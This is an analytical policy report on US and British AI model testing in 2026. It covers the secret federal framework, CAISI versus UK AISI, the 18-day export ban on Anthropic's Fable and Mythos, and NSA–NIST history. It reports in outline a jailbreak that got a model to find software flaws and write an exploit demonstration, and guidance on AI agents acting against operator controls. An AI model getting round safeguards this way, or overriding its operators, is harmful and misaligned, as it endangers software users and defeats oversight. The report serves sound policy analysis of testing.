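A White House official told Semafor that the leads had finished the framework by the August 1, 2026 deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Under the order, they were to design it "with AI developers", but Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on August 4, the day officials were to brief them. It is also unclear how final the framework was. An official described it as finalised in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, while Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the companies were reviewing the current draft.

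Forlini also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing would then have to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing its terms. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already filed suit under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted the text of the scheme, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. Later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

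The refusal came in an October 30 letter with an index of the withheld records. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government withheld every page. The most detailed account of the index is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that links to the original. As of November 6, the framework remained secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

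The index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated July 31. It also lists 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government had therefore treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message dates from June 25, about five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. That fits Semafor's expectation that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way.

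The index also bears on the source of the scheme's authority. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of an executive order on AI security dated May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final order. The draft includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and government lawyers. Its contents are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it cites a statute. The published order cites only the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

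The dispute is about whether to disclose the procedure, and few critics want the benchmark itself made public. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still changing.

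Chilson's argument is more convincing, because a company gains no advantage on a secret test by learning who runs it, how long it takes or who hears about a bad result. The government has a stronger case for keeping the partners' names secret, since it says they come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the National Cyber Director's office. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish the qualifications that a trusted partner needs, so that the government would not have to name any customer. A hospital that wanted early access could then at least see whether it qualified.

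### Additions in the autumn

The civilian and security agencies still work together on some problems outside the framework. On October 16, CAISI, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guidance as covering agents that take significant actions without instruction and against their operator's controls, including unauthorised financial transactions. The guidance therefore extends well beyond the cyber capabilities in Executive Order 14409, but it is voluntary for developers.

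Trump also added another coordinator, a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which he announced on October 4. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In that voluntary accord, made in September 2026, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The force's members met the companies on December 3 to set dates, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor the safety of its models. Each also agreed to aim for a first review by an independent committee of its board by the end of January 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves.

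## Can a testing body without legal powers affect what is released?

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), like CAISI, tests frontier models with the developers' consent and has no power to hold them back. In June 2026, however, the US government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both testers had worked with these companies, so the episode gives some idea of how much their findings influence officials who have to decide quickly.

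### Budgets, staff and access

The table compares the two bodies as they stood in autumn 2026. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute and the annual report of its former ministry, DSIT (2026). The American figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and ABC News.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
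|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million from Congress, unchanged for three years | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Access to models | Agreements with five developers | Agreements with the major developers; more than 30 models tested |
| Head | Acting director, who also runs NIST | Interim director |
| Place in government | NIST, inside the Commerce Department | Cabinet Office |

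Press reports disagree about the size of the budget gap, mostly because they count CAISI's funding differently. The Associated Press report on ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million from Congress at about one-eighth of the British figure, while Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million into $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, UK AISI's £66 million is roughly $89 million, which is 8.9 times the $10 million and 5.9 times the $15 million. The AP's slightly lower ratio may reflect rounding or another exchange rate. Its comparison is the better guide to what Congress provides each year, while Transformer's is the better guide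 to what CAISI can spend this year.

Mint's *AI oversight* mentions a larger sum, £240 million, that the British government gave UK AISI in 2025. At £66 million a year that would last more than three and a half years, so it is presumably a multi-year grant. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, which may also cover several years. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had lobbied for an increase, according to its *Budget Bytes*. British companies, like the American ones that praised CAISI, seem happy with a body that tests only with their consent.

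UK AISI is also better connected. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The following month the government abolished the science ministry and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The government's page for the AI Security Institute now lists it under the Cabinet Office too.

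CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Transformer still credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Such people would be hard to replace. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

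### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

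Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Tech Policy Press reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

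The two sides give different accounts of the hours before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and simply asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

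Accounts also differ on what Amazon had found. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models, its own and other companies', and that all of them reproduced the exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker gained nothing new from the trick. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other testing companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. A government laboratory could have settled this by running the prompts on Fable and on older models and publishing the comparison. CAISI had the expertise, but it stopped publishing that same June.

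Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos again. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

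### Did CAISI's findings matter?

CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision to ban it, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department formally imposed the ban, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick apparently mattered less. Fall, then CAISI's director, is not among the seven officials who weighed in at the start, according to a list first reported by Politico and repeated by Transformer. He held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

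Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave Congress a different impression in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI handled assessment. But Anthropic writes that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An assessment that praised a model's safeguards would be an odd reason to ban it. Anthropic had an interest in reporting the praise, and CAISI may have reached this view only after the ban. Still, Transformer's account fits the known sequence of events better than Kessler's. CAISI probably had more influence on the decision to lift the ban, since officials then needed someone to check that the new classifier worked.

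CAISI had a clearer role with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick also called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him against releasing the model publicly without agencies' approval.

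OpenAI complied and began a limited release on June 26. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on July 9. The same source described a government "green light", but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Smillie (2026) reported that Altman did not specify the changes. They may have included better safeguards in response to CAISI's tests, or concerned only who got access and when.

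OpenAI was under no legal order, but two weeks earlier it had seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. CAISI's tests therefore mattered in July partly because BIS, another office in the Commerce Department, could act against companies that refused them. But BIS does not have to wait for CAISI or agree with it before acting.

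### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This one relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

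- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Ten days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had given Commerce only a consulting role in the new testing scheme. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) contrasts that role with the sweeping authority the department then claimed. The role and the claim are legally compatible, because the export power comes from a statute and the order rules out compulsory licensing only under its own section on testing. That distinction hardly helps a developer that had just read that the scheme would be voluntary and then saw Commerce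 demand a licence before officials had even built the classified test.

The stronger legal objections concern export law itself. People who use Fable send it requests over the internet and receive answers, but they never obtain the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat this kind of remote software use as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not yet cover it.

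Commerce could reply that a user can sometimes extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes the machine-readable version of a program, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

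Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define controlled technology to include information necessary to develop or use certain items, and he thinks this arguably covers a model's answers if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. That alone would not justify banning every foreigner from asking Fable anything. Commerce would also have to show that the safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, so on this argument the ban's legality depends on a question that CAISI exists to answer.

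The ban is also hard to reconcile with the provision on military intelligence, because that provision concerns particular countries and Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so a court may have little reason to decide these questions.

Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce could therefore act without consulting the NSA or the Energy laboratories, which are among the government's best-qualified examiners. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical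 characteristics that concern it, it could publish a control that applies to every developer. Such a control would also give a tester's measurements a definite legal consequence.

### What UK AISI's findings led to

British ministers told Parliament that UK AISI was one of the few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the model "regardless" and asked for a legal power to delay such releases. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the finding. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak does not contradict the peer's account, because UK AISI may have found narrower ones.

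Developers do at least record UK AISI's work. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Their cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have reported its own discoveries privately, so this does not prove that it found less, but customers reading the cards can learn only about UK AISI's findings. A listed vulnerability shows that the developer received the finding and was willing to disclose it, but does not by itself show that the developer fixed the problem. UK AISI claims only that its close access lets it "support" companies' safety decisions.

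UK AISI can also help the people a model might endanger. After the institute tested Mythos and Fable, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers, to advise companies and regulators. The minister told the Lords that basic precautions would make such models less effective in an attack. The NCSC and UK AISI also published joint guidance on preparing defences. A hospital can follow this advice even if the developer does not change its model, so the tests may reduce harm without altering a release.

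The July reorganisation could weaken this link because it put AI policy and cybersecurity in different departments. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked in SC Media UK whether the two would remain coordinated, because UK AISI and the NCSC have to work closely together.

Tests can also miss a harm altogether. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. The institute's listed research examples include cyber misuse, safeguards and loss of control, but not abusive images. A legal power to delay releases would have helped only if someone had also told the institute to test for such images.

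### Would compulsion cost a tester its access?

The minister in the Lords made the usual argument for keeping testing voluntary when she said that developers respect UK AISI and "that is why it has early access". This is plausible, because a company that expects useful advice may lend engineers and show unfinished work, whereas one that fears a ban may hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer the questions. UK AISI has agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 models, which shows that companies will cooperate without compulsion, at least with a tester that cannot block a release.

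But a testing body that relies on consent can lose access, especially if it belongs to a foreign government. Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, which on its face included British testers. In October a British minister announced that UK AISI was "now" evaluating the latest models "following work with" developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This suggests that the institute had to negotiate its access, and that the developers' agreement may not have been enough on its own.

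Pressure can also give testers more access to models. On the day Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for tests. Some of this built on nearly two years of cooperation, so the controls were not the only cause. The company also asked for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process.

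A legislature could require developers to provide access while giving another body the decision on release. That would protect the tester from a developer that refuses to cooperate, though not from a minister who ignores the results. The June ban shows the opposite danger as well, since officials acted on a jailbreak whose seriousness nobody had publicly established. As Anthropic points out, governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

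- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. Companies should not be the only judges of jailbreaks of their own models, so CAISI or UK AISI could do the scoring. If officials had agreed in advance how to respond to a high score, a tester without legal powers could have told them on June 12 whether the case for a ban was strong.

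## Should testing sit with a civilian institute or a security agency?

Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the central role in testing models for cyber capabilities and gave NIST, CAISI's parent, only a right to be consulted. The two agencies also competed in the 1980s over which should set security standards for government computers that held no classified information. Congress sided with the civilian institute, but the NSA soon regained much of its influence.

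### The contest over unclassified computers

The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, had been responsible for standards for the government's civilian computers since 1965. President Reagan changed this on September 17, 1984, with NSDD-145. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the field. He could review and approve all security standards, and he was to run a centre that would evaluate and certify computer systems. The Bureau could issue only the security standards that a steering group of senior officials approved. The national security adviser chaired the group, and the commerce secretary, who oversaw the Bureau, had no seat on it.

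The directive covered both classified information and unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. The rationale was that harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a list of spare parts and a schedule of port visits might together show what is wrong with a submarine. But that reasoning can apply to almost any government file.

In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the directive a positive step. Four months later, in testimony on the *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985, H.R. 2889* (1985), it objected that the directive did not divide responsibilities between the Defense Department and the civilian agencies.

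The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, gives a more critical account. Its *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal memo in which NSA official Clinton Brooks wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. EPIC also writes that a second policy, from national security adviser John Poindexter, extended the NSA's authority to computers outside government. That may overstate the policy's reach, because the full title of the steering group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) mentions only federal systems.

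Congress responded with the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on January 8, 1988. It made the Bureau responsible for security standards for sensitive information in federal computers, except for classified systems and certain military and intelligence systems. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines, but only as far as it found them suitable. The president could still reject or change a standard, but he could not delegate that power, and he had to notify two congressional committees and publish the decision. Anyone who wanted to overrule the Bureau on security grounds therefore had to persuade the president to do so publicly.

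### How the NSA regained its influence

In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on carrying out the act. It set up a working group of three people from each agency to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. Neither agency could act on the issue in the meantime. NIST also agreed to seek the NSA's help on all cryptographic matters, and to accept the NSA's security ratings of products without evaluating them again.

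Two months later a GAO official told a House subcommittee that this gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. Socolar (1989) pointed out in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that the appeal route could lead the president to block a standard before it was published, without the notice to Congress that the act required.

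The agencies disagreed. NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) that the memorandum provided "a structure for discussions" when civilian and security concerns conflicted. Brooks gave a fuller defence to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology. He argued that if the NSA waited until NIST proposed a standard in public, the technology would already be out (OTA, *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, 1994). This is a serious argument, because nobody can make a published technique secret again. The agencies also had a practical reason for accepting the NSA's ratings, since companies had feared that each product would need two demanding evaluations, one at each agency.

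NIST was also short of money. According to OTA, its appropriation for computer security rose from $1.0 million in fiscal 1988 to $2.7 million in 1989, and its computer security staff roughly doubled from 17. But from 1990 some 30 to 40 percent of the funding came from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department. NIST relied on the defence establishment for advice as well. A NIST representative told auditors that the institute could not develop and evaluate cryptographic algorithms without help, and GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) concluded that NIST "follows NSA's lead" on certain cryptographic standards.

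The auditors describe five disputes. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the table was the main federal method for scrambling data, and a key is the secret number that unscrambles the data.

| Dispute | What NIST wanted | What the NSA wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption, 1982 | A federal standard, chosen from algorithms that outsiders submitted | An end to the project | NIST ended it |
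| Use of DES, 1987–88 | Continued general use | Use for financial transactions only | NIST kept general use |
| Making DES keys, 1989 | A standard method by which users could make strong keys | No standard; the NSA offered to make the keys | NIST dropped the standard |
| Digital signatures, 1989–91 | One algorithm for signing messages and exchanging keys | An algorithm that only signs | NIST proposed the NSA's algorithm |
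| Encryption with government access to keys, 1990–93 | A public algorithm that works in software | A secret algorithm on a chip | The president told NIST to write a standard for the NSA's system |

The third dispute shows the conflict between the NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and reading foreign ones. According to a NIST memorandum, the NSA's chief concern about the proposed standard was that private companies would build stronger systems and so "have better security", which an agency responsible only for protecting computers would have considered a success.

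GAO found that the NSA prevailed, but did not examine whether its security concerns were valid. The memorandum cannot be the only source of the NSA's influence, because the agency had already stopped the public-key project seven years earlier. Some of that influence must have come from knowing more about cryptography than anyone at NIST.

NIST and NSA officials told OTA that the act's presidential veto had never been used, which they took as proof that the agencies' relationship worked. But NIST may instead have given way before disagreements could reach the president, and outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether it was cooperating or giving in.

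### A flawed standard

The dependence on the NSA damaged NIST's reputation two decades later. In 2006 NIST published several methods for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, relied on constants that the NSA had supplied. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that made the generator's output predictable. Anyone with that secret could work out the keys and read the encrypted messages.

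NIST left the method in its standard for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it. In 2014 an outside committee that advises NIST's director reviewed how the institute develops cryptographic standards. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

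The case partly supports openness. Publication let two outsiders find the weakness within about a year, which would have been much harder with a secret standard. But NIST did not remove the method until the news reports forced it to.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. The report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied mostly on unnamed sources. They also said the White House had made CAISI take down the announcement of its May agreements with developers. CAISI continued to test models and advise other agencies in private.

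Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over evaluation. Others were annoyed that the order told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing and that the whole administration was "working closely together". The unnamed officials were involved in the dispute, so their view of Cairncross's motives deserves some caution. But a national security memo published that month also suggests a shift toward security officials, since its section on AI threats mentions them and not CAISI.

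CAISI's best-known public work was its testing of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of the newer V4 Pro in May 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser that these reports exposed serious security weaknesses. He said researchers, developers and businesses could use the reports to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He named no company that had done so, but he used the reports himself as evidence of how American and Chinese models compared.

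Budd called the NSA's cyber expertise "world-class" and asked the White House to have CAISI work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". OpenAI had also lobbied to preserve CAISI's power and wanted it to have more money and duties. David Sacks worried that overzealous testing would slow deployment no matter who did it.

### What a security agency can add

A security agency such as the NSA knows which attacks foreign intelligence services use and which defences they have already beaten. If a model finds a way into a common type of router, a civilian examiner can confirm that the attack works, but an NSA examiner may also know whether a foreign service has used it for years or it is new, which could determine how urgently anyone should act. The NSA also has secure facilities and staff whose job is to break into well-defended networks.

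*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the arrangement but gives a good reason for keeping the cyber benchmark secret: classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Brooks's argument from the 1990s applies here too. If a tester publishes a working attack before anyone has repaired the software, a hospital using that software could be harmed in ways the tester cannot undo.

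The NSA has also used its knowledge to protect the public. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) reports that the agency's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, quietly improved the security of domestic communications, and that the agency supported looser export controls on encryption in the late 1990s. The NSA had opposed a standard for stronger keys in 1989, so its commitment to weak encryption was not permanent. But the public hardly noticed this work, so it can't have done much to reassure people.

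The two jobs could still conflict over AI. If a model finds unknown software flaws, defenders can repair them, but spies can use them to break into foreign computers. The order's clearinghouse can send the flaws to software makers, but only if the testers report them. Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had kept some for its own use.

### What publication can add

Outsiders also found a flaw in the last system in the table, the chip with the secret algorithm. The flaw was in the part meant to give investigators access to messages, and the press reported it in 1994, after the government had adopted the standard. OTA observed that more open inspection would have let the government deal with such problems before they became news. An AI benchmark can contain comparable mistakes. A test might give the model a broken tool and record the model's failure as a lack of ability. If only a few cleared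 officials see the test, the mistake may go uncorrected for years.

Secrecy can also put off the companies that a government wants to help. In 1985 the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing new DES products after 1987. It planned to replace DES with a classified algorithm that it would control and whose quality customers could not check. The American Bankers Association objected that the NSA might control the keys and that banks could not use a secret American method abroad. The NSA offered to work with chip makers on replacement parts, but GAO reports that none expressed interest.

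Hickok expects foreign governments to react the same way if the NSA certifies AI systems. That seems likely after the events of 2013, at least for countries the NSA spies on. But an institute with close ties to an intelligence agency can still do public work, such as UK AISI's joint guidance with GCHQ's cyber centre.

A civilian institute also considers a wider range of risks. The NSA has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could help someone culture a virus, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Much of the expertise on test detection is in companies and universities, whose researchers need to compare methods and repeat one another's experiments. Publishing evaluations lets these researchers find and correct errors in them.

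But a civilian institute does not necessarily represent the public. A National Academies report on computer security concluded that the main missions of bodies such as NIST and the NSA limited what they could do, and that government agencies were poorly suited to represent users outside government.

Testers can also keep a test secret and still publish much of what they learn. They can withhold the questions and the working attacks but report the model's overall score, the kinds of task it performed and how it compares with other models. The score might tell criminals which model to use, but they can already find that out by trying the models on sale. If a model is unreleased, the tester can delay publishing until it is released or the developer has fixed any weakness the test found.

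The one better justification for the June halt was that outsiders could estimate the classified threshold if CAISI published cyber scores and the government's choice of covered models became known. If the government covered a model that scored 70 but not one that scored 65, the threshold would probably lie between those scores. This is a reason to withhold some cyber results or publish them in broad bands, but it does not justify withholding evaluations of biological risk or of a Chinese model's tendency to obey malicious instructions.

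The old dispute also shows how secrecy affects oversight. Congress could question the 1989 memorandum because auditors had read it and could testify about it in public. Hickok points out that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. It also gives GAO no role.

### Dividing the work by hazard

One compromise is for the NSA to run cyber tests, the agencies that know nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to test for those risks, and CAISI to do the rest, with the agencies lending each other staff. This uses each agency's knowledge and leaves most of the work to civilians. The TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI chairs, already resembles this arrangement.

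Its first weakness is that a model can combine abilities that are tested separately. Suppose a model cannot design a dangerous virus but can break into a laboratory's computers and steal a design. The biologists would record that it failed to design the virus, and the NSA would record that it broke into an ordinary network. Unless someone is assigned to test combinations of abilities, neither would report that the model could obtain the design.

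Sharing staff can help, but it may also bring the security agency's secrecy into CAISI. People with security clearances usually need official permission before they publish on related subjects. If CAISI's best examiners spent half the year on classified cyber tests, their public work might also slow down. Staff on loan also return to their own agency, which decides their promotions. CAISI would therefore need enough examiners of its own to question what the NSA tells it, as the 2014 review recommended for cryptographers.

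That takes money, and Congress often assigns NIST duties without paying for them. Two laws passed in 2002 gave the institute substantial new work on computer security, but Congress did not appropriate funds for it, according to a report from ISPAB, a board that advises NIST on security and privacy. If the NSA covered CAISI's shortfall, as the Defense Department partly did for NIST in the 1990s, the civilian half of the compromise would depend on funding from the agency it was supposed to balance.

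The federal scheme's current leadership makes such a balance harder to achieve. The Brennan Center argues that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks. The Treasury could still be useful, since banks are likely to be among the first to need warning of a dangerous model. CISA ought to be the natural civilian partner on cyber defence, but as of June 2026 it had gone without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. Because the Treasury lacks expertise and CISA is short of staff, the NSA will probably make most of the technical judgements.

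Dividing testing by hazard also requires a rule for disagreements between agencies. The 1989 memorandum froze a project until the agencies or their superiors settled the dispute, which favoured whichever agency preferred inaction. The freeze could last more than 60 days, whereas under the 2026 order a developer gives the government access for at most 30. If the NSA and CAISI disputed a finding under the old rule, the model could be on sale before they reached agreement.

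The opposite default would suit AI testing better. CAISI could publish its findings after a fixed period unless the NSA identified particular passages that would help an attacker, and an official outside both agencies could decide any appeal within days. The NSA could still keep a working exploit secret, but it could not suppress a whole report by declining to agree. If it objected often, the appeals would leave a record for Congress to examine.

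## Should the tester answer to those who promote the industry?

CAISI is a civilian body, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Its parent agency, NIST, has an official mission to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness, and a July 2025 executive order put the department in charge of promoting exports of American AI. The same secretary therefore oversees both AI export promotion and AI testing. CAISI's leaders can also lose their jobs whenever the White House is unhappy with them. A government can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

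Writers on regulation use the term "dual mandate" for a duty to both promote an industry and keep it safe. The United States has broken up two agencies that had a dual mandate, one in nuclear power and one in offshore oil.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging utilities to build reactors and deciding whether each reactor was safe. In 1961, the AEC put its safety staff under a separate director, but he still answered to the same commissioners as the people promoting reactors.

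The safety staff also relied on the promotional side for evidence. The AEC's reactor development division ran the safety research, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses. Research on emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor core with water if a main pipe breaks, had to compete with the breeder for money. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, most of the emergency water ran out through the break before reaching the simulated core. The AEC replied, fairly, that the rig was tiny compared with a power reactor and might not behave like one. But at hearings on the AEC's cooling rules in 1972 and 1973, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the evidence behind the rules.

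The dual mandate mattered even without falsified results, because it influenced which experiments the AEC paid for, and the safety staff then had to judge reactors on whatever evidence existed.

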